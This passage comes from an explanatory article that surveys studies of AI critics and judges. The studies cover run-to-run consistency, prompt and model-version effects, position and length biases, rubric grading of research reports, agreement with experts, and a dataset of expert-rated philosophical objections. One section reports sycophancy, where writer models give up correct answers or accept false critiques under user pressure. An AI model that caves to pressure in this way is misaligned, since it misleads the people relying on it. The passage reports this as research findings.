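Ghosh and colleagues didn't assess whether the objections were correct. An objection to a minor error, such as a wrong number in an appendix, can be correct, and many of the models' points were valid requests for extra checks. But a relay with an hour available could easily use it all on points that don't change the conclusion.

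This habit appears to be new. Less than 30% of GPT-5's objections involved the appendix, compared with about 60–70% for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It may also be spreading to people. In reviews posted by human reviewers for ICLR, the share rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 and 28% in 2026. Reviewers are probably copying points from AI models, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Repeated runs

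Some models are more consistent between runs than others. In the study by Leysen and colleagues, the two most consistent reviewers changed their rating of an identical paper in 5–6% of cases when asked only for a rating. In the other setups, the rating changed in 10–38% of cases.

Averages can hide inconsistency between runs. In *Review Arcade* (2026), repeated runs hardly changed a model's accuracy across a whole set of papers, because individual changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The scores of individual papers were much less stable, and the researchers considered single AI reviews generally too unstable to be reliable. A relay usually has only one report, so it benefits little from the stability of the average.

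Combining several runs of an AI critic may improve its accuracy very little. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) ran a range of models and prompts ten times on two tasks. A majority vote beat a single run in only 14 of 64 cases, and the average gain in accuracy was below 0.003. The runs already agreed closely, with average kappas of 0.885 and 0.760, and voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. Litvak likewise found that running one critic three times caught no additional planted errors.

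Variation between runs can also mislead researchers. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested whether a model reviews a text better in a fresh session than in the session that produced it. The paper's first version stated that the fresh session did better in all three runs, but a later version corrects this to one of the three. The researchers also excluded one run of the competing method because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results, and they couldn't confirm that a model had written them.

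On average, a fresh session still did better than a second review in the original session. It is unclear whether a fresh session also does better than a single review in the original session. A relay might as well start a new chat, since doing so is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weaker than the first version suggested.

### Wording and requests to be harsh

In *Review Arcade*, changing the prompt altered the models' accuracy far more than rerunning the same prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's scores for accepted papers had an average error of 0.58 with its best prompt and 0.88 across all the prompts. No prompt was consistently best across models, or across accepted and rejected papers for the same model.

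People often ask a critic model to be harsh, hoping to avoid polite approval. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this by having GPT-OSS-120b score four models' explanations for a sample of 400 texts on nine criteria, first with an ordinary prompt and then with three added lines telling it to be a "harsh but fair evaluator". Average scores were lower and more spread out with the added lines. On logical flow, for example, three of the models dropped from about 4.9 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.5.

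Overton considers the wider spread an improvement, but there was no reference standard to show whether the new scores were more accurate. The scores that the judge, GPT-OSS, gave its own explanations are a reason for doubt. The harsh prompt lowered their average for logical flow from 4.86 to 3.63, a far larger drop than for any other model, which moved GPT-OSS from roughly level with the others to clearly last. A harsh prompt will probably produce more criticism, which is useful if the relay has time to check it, but a low score after such a prompt is weak evidence that a text is bad.

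### Changing the model or version

Models differ in how highly they rate papers overall and in how they rank them. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, the reviewers' average ratings for the same 150 papers ranged from 3.95 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 8.08 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the specialised Jev gave an average of 8.43. Correlations between the models' rankings were between 0.15 and 0.66.

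A new version of a familiar model can be just as different. Chen and colleagues had judges classify peer reviews by whether the reasoning seemed impressionistic, analytical, mixed or absent. They measured agreement on up to 85 reviews:

| Comparison | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two runs | 84% | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 71% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0.14 |

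The older Claude model agreed more with another company's model than with its successor. The categories are abstract and the sample is small, so the kappa of 0.14 shouldn't be taken as typical of new versions. Still, if the company updates the critic model between drafts and the revised report scores higher, the relay should have the new model score both drafts before concluding that the report improved.

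### Consistent and wrong

*Reliability without Validity*, a June 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, collected about 541,000 judgments on three tests and found two judges that were consistent but biased, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the judges tested for both consistency and bias, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, scoring 0.992 for agreement between runs, where 1 is perfect. It also had the strongest order bias. With every pair shown in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. On the test with objectively correct answers, its kappa was only 0.29.

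Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the same problem, with a consistency of 0.988 while choosing one position about 62% of the time. Rerunning a judge can't reveal a bias towards position, formatting or author labels. Testing for one requires changing the suspected cause and checking whether the judgment changes.

Agreement between judges can be misleading for a similar reason. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of AI reviewers agreed with each other more than human committees did, and took this as a sign that they measured quality more reliably. But agreement was especially high between models from the same family, which may share preferences. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two AI judges from different companies agreed more than 70% of the time on every aspect of literature reviews, including those on which they matched experts poorly.

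Choosing a judge by its rank on one test is also risky. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges by kappa on a test of human preferences but twentieth on the test of correctness. Norman and colleagues recommend checking a judge on at least two kinds of test, swapping the order, repeating each judgment at least three times, and reporting kappa alongside raw agreement.

The researchers' warning about raw agreement is sensible, but their explanation of why it differs from kappa is incomplete. On the preference test, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third. But that much chance agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% excludes pairs that people considered equal and the kappa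 apparently includes them.

People can test their own AI judges with free software from the research organisation RAND. The software, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), creates variants of a set of graded texts. Some are exact duplicates, some have a different layout, wording or length, and others are changed so that the opposite verdict is correct. The researchers tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges gave the expected score in 60–79% of cases on two safety tests with mostly yes-or-no answers, but in only 37–53% of cases on school essays scored from 1 to 6.

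Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do, but the essay results support this only weakly. On average, the judges gave the expected score to 35–53% of the essays with a new layout and to only 38% of the exact duplicates, so most of the apparent effect could be ordinary variation between runs. Each of these tests used only ten essays.

The results on variants that reversed the correct verdict are arguably more worrying. On the two safety tests, the judges gave the new correct verdict only 50% and 63% of the time on average. A judge that never changed its verdict would fail on these variants despite scoring perfectly on every stability test.

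### How writer models respond to criticism

Criticism is useful only if the writer model responds to it well. The model can give up a correct claim because someone objects, or keep a wrong one despite a good objection. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for giving in to please the user.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones when challenged on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the user objected without giving a reason and asked whether the model was sure. When Qwen3-4B could use up to 1,024 tokens in its reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 71.7%. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy fell slightly.

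Whether such an objection helps depends on how good the answers already are. If c is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy improves only when it starts below:

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. If a writer model with the same rates wrote a report with 1,000 claims, 950 of them right, doubting every claim would fix about 22 errors and introduce about 129. A relay that repeatedly asks "are you sure?" can do more harm when the report is more accurate.

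Current models vary widely in how well they resist pressure to call correct work wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems, along with a student's insistence that the solutions were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon confirmed the correct solution 98.5% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5%. Some of GLM-5.3-Flash's failures were on problems it couldn't solve anyway, so its failure rate overstates how often it gave in to pressure.

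Critic models usually give reasons, which can make a false objection more persuasive. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added a user's wrong answer to each exercise, sometimes with a justification that another model had written when it made that mistake. Every model became less accurate. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models without the suggested answers, but they were highly vulnerable to these justifications. Even a capable writer model therefore shouldn't be relied on to reject a bad critique.

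Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, followed criticism all the way to the revised answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad maths problems. A critic then accepted or rejected each solution, and the writer model revised the rejected ones once. The critic was either the same model or gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family:

| | Same model | gpt-oss-20b |
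|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 | 27 of 48 |
| Right answers rejected | 18 of 52 | 1 of 52 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 9 | 12 |
| Right answers spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

The model judged its own work much more harshly than gpt-oss-20b did, which is the opposite of self-preference. The writer model ignored 15 of the 18 false rejections and changed a right answer to a wrong one in the other three cases. It also ignored some correct rejections, 9 of 41 from the same model and 3 of 27 from gpt-oss-20b. More often, it responded to a correct rejection by trying to fix the answer and produced a different wrong one.

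Accuracy improved significantly over no review when the critic was gpt-oss-20b, which is from another model family, but not when the critic was the same model. However, the difference between the two critics' final results could be due to chance. Being from another family also wasn't enough by itself, since a third critic, Llama 3.1 8B, could solve almost none of the problems and didn't change a single final answer. The advantage of gpt-oss-20b may come from its skill at maths. It also rejected fewer answers partly because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

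Criticism works better when the writer model can see the evidence. In *PaperAnchor*, an automatic check recalculated the numbers in a draft and showed the writer model the correct values. Writer models of three sizes fixed every planted error, one of them even after a note from the lead author told it not to weaken the headline results. Wrong numbers are a favourable case because a computer can check them, but a relay can similarly include the source passage or calculation with an objection.

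Who a model thinks made an argument can also affect its answer. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) studied models that discuss a question and can change their answers. Hiding who made each argument reduced wrong changes of answer more than useful ones, and the distortions from showing identities grew as discussions went on. A relay could therefore pass on an objection without saying whether it came from a rival model, an expert or the writer model itself.

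Making a model more stubborn is a poor way to keep it from giving in. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that methods for preventing this can also make models worse at accepting real evidence. Lee observed this in Qwen3-4B by altering the model's internal activity while it answered without reasoning. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Telling the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

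*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes having the model record its claims and its confidence in each before it reads any feedback. Before pasting in the critique, a relay can try this by asking the writer model which sources support its main claims. If the model then abandons a claim, the relay can check whether the critique answers the evidence the model gave for it.

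## Agreement with experts on research reports

Comparing three research reports takes an expert most of an hour, so people who build research systems usually have AI judges grade the reports. Researchers test these judges by planting flaws in a report to see whether its grade falls, or by asking experts to grade the same reports.

### Grading with a rubric

Researchers usually give an AI judge a rubric so that it doesn't have to interpret "quality" on its own. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a 101-item rubric for expert-level reports, drawing on 80 existing standards from fields such as medicine, law and finance.

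One of their criteria is scope, meaning whether the report states what it covers, what it leaves out and what it assumes, and sticks to this throughout. A judge would apply it to the bus report roughly as follows:

1. The judge receives the official's question, the whole report and the rubric.
2. For the scope criterion, it looks for statements of what the report covers. Suppose the report gives its time period but never mentions that it ignores the cost of chargers.
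3. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 and a short reason, such as "4, because the report doesn't say which costs it excludes".
4. Once the judge has scored every item, software averages the scores of related items and combines the results into an overall grade.

The overall grade can hide a serious problem. If all 101 items counted equally, lowering one score from 8 to 3 would reduce the average by only about 0.05 points. The missing battery costs could therefore reverse the bus report's conclusion but barely change its grade. The lowest item scores and the reasons for them are more useful to a relay.

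### Does a flaw lower the score?

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI judges on 472 pairs of texts. To make each pair, an AI editor added one flaw to a short passage of a text and left the rest unchanged, and two people checked the result. Of the flaws, 200 were in finished reports. The others were in the record of how an AI agent did its research, with 140 in its reasoning and 132 in its use of tools such as web search.

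The judge scored the original and the altered version separately, and passed only if the original got a strictly higher score. These are the pass rates for some of the stronger judges, using a rubric and reading the whole text at once:

| Judge | Flaws in reasoning | Flaws in tool use | Flaws in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26% | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 27% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 51% | 38% |
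| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% | 53% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 28% | 33% |

The best result in each column comes from one of these five judges. Equal scores count as failures, so a judge that gave every text a 7 would pass 0% of the time. Most of the figures are below 50%, but for this reason they don't show that the judges are worse than a coin flip. The pass rates don't separate ties from cases where the judge preferred the flawed version.

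Some of the ties were probably reasonable. One planted flaw changes "admits" to "admit" in a report about equations, which hardly deserves a lower grade. Other flaws are more serious, such as swapping two citations or reversing the advice on when to use each of two traffic models.

The low pass rates therefore show that a single flaw changes scores little, as in *PaperAnchor*, but they do not show that the judges missed the flaws. The pass rates are better evidence against relying on scores than against relying on written critiques.

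Judges reacted to some kinds of flaw more than others. GPT-5.4 passed the test in 10 of 11 cases where the agent had picked the wrong tool, but no judge passed in more than 52% of cases where the agent had made a claim that its sources didn't support. In finished reports, most of the stronger judges did best on incoherence, such as the reversed traffic advice, and worse on missing content and drifting off topic, where the highest pass rate was 43%.

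Scoring a report one passage at a time helped, especially with a rubric:

| Judge | Whole report, no rubric | Whole report, rubric | By passage, no rubric | By passage, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32% | 38% | 35% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 33% | 23% | 57% |

A small flaw affects a paragraph's score more than a long report's, but judges noticed drifting off topic more easily when they read the whole text. It therefore makes sense to have a critic model review a report section by section, and then to ask it separately about the whole report. Reviewing more passages also creates more chances for false alarms, which this test doesn't measure.

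Pass rates fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once. Some drop is inevitable, because a single tie or mistake is enough to fail. The drop is still a warning for anyone who asks a writer model for several drafts and lets an AI judge pick the best.

### Does the conclusion follow?

A report can get every fact right and still reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *ReportLogic*, set aside whether a report's facts are true and asked whether a reader can trace how it reaches its conclusions. They divide this into three levels:

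- *Macro-logic* concerns the whole report. It should take a clear position, give every section a purpose, and not contradict itself.
- *Expositional logic* concerns the path from one passage to the next. The report should explain new ideas before using them, and each point should lead to the next.
- *Structural logic* concerns individual arguments. The report should give evidence for its main claims, explain why the evidence supports them, and state their limits.

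The bus report's estimate of fuel savings fails on structural logic because it relies on figures from another city, without a reason to expect similar savings in a place where electricity costs much more. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a reason that links evidence to a claim a *warrant*.

Three annotators compared pairs of reports on these points, and the majority view counted as correct. An AI judge got credit only if it chose the same winner as the annotators with the reports presented in both orders. On three sets of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators 69–74% of the time and GPT-5 63–72%. A smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task matched them 73–75% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other 82% of the time.

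Some of this agreement may come from shared instructions. The annotators and the AI judges used the same rubric for each pair of reports, written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which suggested where to look and gave examples of good and bad passages. Without a rubric, the annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time, and their kappa was 0.37 instead of 0.71. But if Claude overlooked a flaw when writing a rubric, the annotators and the judges may all have overlooked it too.

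Zhao and colleagues also tried to fool the judges in 300 cases. In one experiment, they changed a report's presentation without changing its logic. Making the report longer won a judge's preference most reliably. Changing its structure or making it look better supported also worked to some extent. This is a cleaner test of length than Norman and colleagues' comparison, because the logic stayed the same.

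In another experiment, the researchers damaged one aspect of a report's logic and checked whether the judge preferred the damaged version. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, preferred it unusually often when the damage removed a warrant or broke the connection between neighbouring points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such models fill in the missing step themselves and overlook its absence from the report. This would be a serious weakness in a critic model, because the missing step may be what is wrong with the report. For example, a judge that assumes electricity prices are similar in both cities will find the bus report's argument sound.

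There is little evidence that reasoning in general causes this. GPT-5 also reasons before answering, but it was much harder to fool. Turning on extra reasoning slightly improved Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the annotators on all three sets of questions, but on one set it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement from 74% to 42%. A simple precaution is to ask the critic model to quote the sentence in the report that justifies each important step. If it can't find one, the relay can pass on that specific gap.

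### Agreement with specialists

Annotators with a rubric are answering a narrower question than a reader who simply wants the better report. In March 2026, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, examined how well an AI judge predicts which report experts prefer. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded reports on computer science questions by averaging four measures:

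- the share of necessary points that the report covers
- the share of its paragraphs that are relevant
- the share of its citations that support the attached claim
- the share of its claims that their citations fully support

Five people with graduate degrees ranked three reports at a time by their own preference, with ties allowed. Their rankings produced 600 pairwise comparisons, each made by two experts. The judge agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time.

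Experts agree with each other so little that a judge can match their agreement rate without being very good at the task. Even when both experts gave the same answer, the judge matched it only 62.4% of the time. Other judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did about equally well, with overall agreement of 52–57%.

The experts disagreed partly because they valued different things. One expert's preferences depended mostly on how well citations supported the claims, while another's depended on relevance and coverage, so no single grade can match both experts.

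A judge's score on one criterion is also a poor guide to which report an expert will prefer. In a smaller test, the judge's scores for coverage matched the experts' preferences in only 25% of comparisons. Agreement rose to 58% when the experts rated coverage itself, so the scores reflected something the experts recognised, though it didn't decide which report they preferred.

Hwang and colleagues then varied how well the experts knew the subject. On 20 questions in or near the experts' fields, the judge's overall grade matched their preferences 65% of the time. On 25 questions the experts wrote about topics they knew intimately, it matched 57% of the time. The researchers conclude that AI judges can stand in for a generally knowledgeable reader better than for a specialist.

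That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two results come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so chance could easily explain the gap. The questions, the number of experts and one of the systems that wrote the reports also changed. On one criterion, paragraph relevance, the judge agreed more with the deeper experts, at 55% compared with 43%.

### What expert guidance adds

An AI judge may do better if a specialist tells it what to look for. For each of 50 topics, Han and colleagues had one specialist write a list of what an adequate report must contain and a second specialist check it. For the bus report, one entry might be "The total cost includes replacing the batteries".

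They then tested what each kind of help added. Experts rated 45 reports, and five AI judges graded the same reports with increasingly detailed instructions:

| Instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement on the better of two reports | Consistency between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an overall grade | 0.64 | 66% | 0.46 |
| Plus broad criteria | 0.67 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Plus 101 rubric items | 0.62 | 78% | 0.33 |
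| Plus expert guidance | 0.75 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two experts compared | 0.81 | 79% | – |

The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement in a similar way to kappa.

Broad criteria made the judges much better at choosing between two reports. Splitting the criteria into 101 items didn't improve the results further, and the judges did slightly worse on both comparisons with experts. Adding the expert guidance then produced the best result in every column. Han and colleagues tested the guidance only on top of the full rubric, so it might work just as well with a short prompt.

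The guidance probably helps because it makes omissions much easier to find. With the list, a critic model only has to check whether the bus report mentions the cost of battery replacement. A relay who knows the subject can list five or ten such requirements in a few minutes, before reading the draft. Someone who doesn't know the subject could ask another model for a list, but that model may miss the same things as the writer model.

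### Why published agreement figures differ

Studies measure agreement in such different ways that their results are hardly comparable. Hwang and colleagues list several tests of research reports in which the AI judge's agreement with people ranged from 50% to 75%. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that five annotators unanimously endorsed 88.6% of an AI judge's scores.

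| Study | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Read the judge's scores and reasons, then marked them reasonable or unreasonable | 97.5% of marks were "reasonable" |
| Han and colleagues | Rated reports | Correlation of 0.75 with guided judges |
| Zhao and colleagues | Compared two reports using an AI-written rubric | 69–74% agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Hwang and colleagues | Ranked reports by their own preference | 51.6% agreement |

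Shi and colleagues' five annotators were shown existing scores on 254 criteria from 10 cases and asked to review them. Unanimity among the five is a weaker standard than it sounds, because each only had to accept that a score was reasonable. Someone who would have given an 8 might well accept a 6 that came with a sensible explanation.

The annotators don't seem to have been finding the same errors. They marked scores "unreasonable" 32 times across 29 different criteria, so two people almost never objected to the same score. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, is at most about 0.07 when calculated from these counts. The study reports Gwet's AC1, which is 0.95 because nearly all of the marks were "reasonable". The judge may have made almost no errors, but the results would look much the same if the annotators had approved any score that seemed plausible.

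Hwang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that seeing the verdict matters. They went back to cases where an expert and the judge had disagreed about whether part of a report was relevant, and showed the expert the judge's reasoning. The experts insisted on their own answer only 15–17% of the time. Otherwise, they switched to the judge's answer or accepted it as a defensible alternative.

Suppose an expert who grades independently disagrees with a judge on 40% of criteria. If the expert still disagrees on 16% of those after reading the judge's reasons, they would call only 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4% of its scores unreasonable. Measured agreement would then be 60% if the expert grades before seeing the judge's scores, but about 94% if the expert reviews those scores and the reasons for them. Some of the increase may be justified, since a good explanation can correct an expert's mistake.

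In other studies, people graded independently. *PseudoBench* reports very high kappas of 0.81 to 0.92, but it had only one annotator, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed. *Deep FinResearch Bench* used eight experts, so its results depend less on one person's taste.

Many studies compare average grades for whole systems. This is useful for choosing a product, but a judge can agree with experts about which system is better while agreeing with them hardly more often than chance about individual reports. Suppose system A is somewhat better than system B, so that a judge and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring A's report on any question. If they choose independently, they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of questions on average. Over 100 questions, though, there is about a 95% chance that both would prefer A more often than not.

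Hwang and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings was 0.25 for individual reports and 0.40 for the six systems. When they left out one system, Elicit, it rose to 0.70, and to 1.00 on comparisons where the experts agreed. They had reason to suspect the Elicit results, because the way they reformatted its reports may have put people off. But leaving out the system with the most disagreement will usually raise the correlation, and only five systems remained. The figure for individual reports matters more because a relay normally has one report to check.

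Easy criteria and easy comparisons raise the overall agreement between a judge and an expert. Suppose nine-tenths of a rubric consists of simple questions, such as whether the report has a conclusion. If the judge and the expert agree on 98% of these but only 55% of the difficult questions, their overall agreement is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 55%, or about 94%. Comparing a very good report with a very bad one also raises agreement. When Hwang and colleagues kept only three systems of clearly different quality, the judge's agreement with the experts rose substantially, as did the experts' agreement with each other.

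The measured agreement also depends on how ties are treated. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. They write that giving half credit in these cases would raise the experts' agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. The calculation must include some other change as well, because half credit for every disagreement would raise agreement to only 77.5%.

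### Which parts AI judges grade well

AI judges perform best when checking a specific claim against a source they are given. Han and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small and cheap model, batches of 20 claims along with the documents they cited. It scored 91.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and detection rate, and cost about $3.50 per thousand claims. Giving it only selected excerpts from the documents reduced the cost to below $1 but lowered the score to 87.3.

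In a follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, the judge and the experts examined the same claims. They agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether each citation was relevant. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts, so a relay should still open the sources for the most important claims.

These results are much better than the pass rates for unsupported claims in Wang and colleagues' test, probably because the tasks are so different. Comparing one claim with one document is a narrow task, whereas a judge that grades a whole report may not check the citation at all. Even if it does, one bad citation has little effect on the grade.

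Judges can probably also be trusted to check whether a report contains the items on a specialist's list. They are much less reliable at noticing that something not on the list is missing, or that the argument has a gap they can fill in themselves. Their overall grades are weak evidence of which of two decent reports is better, and experts often disagree about that too.

A critic model with the right documents will probably notice a misquoted price in the bus report and, if the official asks, check whether the report covers battery replacement. But a grade of 8 out of 10 for "analysis" is very weak evidence of whether fuel savings in another city are a good reason to buy the buses.

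## Agreement with experts on arguments that have no answer key

GiveWell's researchers had to sort their critic model's objections themselves because the models didn't help with filtering. An AI judge that could do this reliably would save a relay a lot of time. Experimenters can test a judge fairly easily on objections about prices or citations, but some objections concern questions that no document can settle. For example, the bus report might argue that the city should care as much about the health of people who aren't born yet as about that of current residents, and a critic model might object that the city's first duty is to current residents. Philosophers disagree about such questions, so nobody has a correct answer to test the judge against.

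Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, start from the idea that experts can disagree about a conclusion and still agree on whether a particular objection is any good. They call a question *conceptual* if nobody knows the right answer or has an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of philosophy fits this description, and so do parts of policy debates, such as what makes a voting system fair.

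One of their examples is a standard objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. The objection is that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. Supporters and opponents can agree that this is a reasonable reply to someone who recommends utilitarianism without restriction, but nearly irrelevant to someone who recommends it only for finite cases. Judging the objection therefore requires knowing exactly what it responds to, but not whether utilitarianism is true.

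### What the experts rated

The dataset is called LMCA, short for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. By August 2026 it contained 560 position texts, 1,461 objections to them and 2,140 expert ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). A position text makes a claim or argues for one, on a topic such as ethics, politics, decision theory or AI safety. Many of these texts come from books, blogs and philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the objections in the 2025 version.

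The experts rated each objection from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What a rating of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The objection completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the objection is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell what the objection argues |
| Dead weight | None of the text contributes to the argument |
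| Single issue | The objection sticks to one problem |
| Overall | The objection refutes the position and is otherwise well made |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives a rough measure of how much an objection weakens an argument. Suppose the bus report's argument would be half as convincing if it had ignored battery replacement (centrality 0.5), and the objection makes an 80% convincing case that it did (strength 0.8). The product is 0.4, so a reader who had accepted the argument should find it about 40% less convincing after reading the objection. The overall rating starts from this product and goes up or down for insight, clarity and errors.

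The rubric also has rules that would help anyone sorting AI critiques. A complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" usually gets a strength of zero unless it names a specific flaw. The remark that a policy "could have other downsides" usually gets zero too, since anyone who proposes a policy knows that. Saying that most philosophers disagree doesn't count either. If an objection makes one good argument and nine bad ones, its correctness score falls, but the product of its centrality and strength usually stays the same. This seems right for someone relaying critiques, who can pass on the good argument and drop the rest.

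### When the experts disagreed

Raters worked without seeing each other's ratings or who had written an objection. When their ratings differed a lot, they discussed why. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation, and the original stayed in the dataset.

As a more thorough check, four researchers rated the same 52 objections, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Most of the large differences shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. The dataset is built on the assumption that experts can do this.

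Three large disagreements remained. One concerned an objection to the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The objection compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. The overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters disagreed about how persuasive the example was. Judging an objection that depends on an intuition like this isn't much easier than judging the conclusion.

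Another disagreement concerned a proposal to force neighbourhoods to match the country's ethnic mix, and the objection that people have a right to choose where they live. Ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether someone proposing this would already have taken that right into account. More often, disagreements came from different readings of an unclear text.

Ratings made before any discussion are better evidence of agreement, because after hours of discussion people may agree partly by giving way to each other. Cooper and colleagues compared Emery Cooper's first ratings with Caspar Oesterheld's on the 209 objections both had rated. Their measure gave half the weight to the gap in overall ratings and the rest to gaps on the other dimensions. The average difference was 0.139, compared with 0.208 between Cooper and GPT-5, the best model at the time. Two other raters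 were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, though the experts' ratings still differed considerably from each other.

The LMCA dataset depends heavily on one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections. The totals imply that more than half of the objections have only one rating, so an AI judge's score on LMCA largely measures its agreement with Cooper. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges. This will have corrected some mistakes, but only ones that counted against the models, so it probably makes them look slightly better than they are.

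The raters may also share a philosophical outlook. Four work together at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two others have helped with the project. Colleagues who often discuss the same problems are likely to have similar ideas about which thought experiments count and how literally to read a text. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. A panel of philosophers from rival schools would be a much harder test of whether experts can agree on objections while disagreeing about conclusions.

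### A tempting objection

The 2025 paper illustrates the difference between a good and a bad objection with a puzzle about "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what ought to happen follows from premises that only describe what is the case. The position text claims to have found a counterexample:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
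2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look like descriptions. Premise 1 describes what someone believes, and premise 2 describes how accurate that person's beliefs are.

Premise 1 contains the word "ought" only as part of a reported belief. Someone who thinks that nobody has a duty to marry anyone can accept the premise without contradiction, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God.

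A better objection is that the "ought" comes in through premise 2. If Aunt Dahlia has beliefs about what people ought to do, then saying those beliefs are all true means saying that people ought to do those things. Premise 2 is therefore partly a moral claim, so the argument hasn't derived an "ought" from descriptions alone.

Three experts rated both objections. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, made one of its largest errors in the dataset on the objection to premise 1:

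| | Premise 1, experts | Premise 1, Claude Opus 4 | Premise 2, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

Opus 4 correctly wrote in its reasoning that premise 1 describes what someone believes, which should have been enough to reject the objection. Instead, it wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and that this was a well-known fallacy. It seems to have matched the objection to a familiar pattern without checking whether the pattern applied. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. Adding a few rated examples to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

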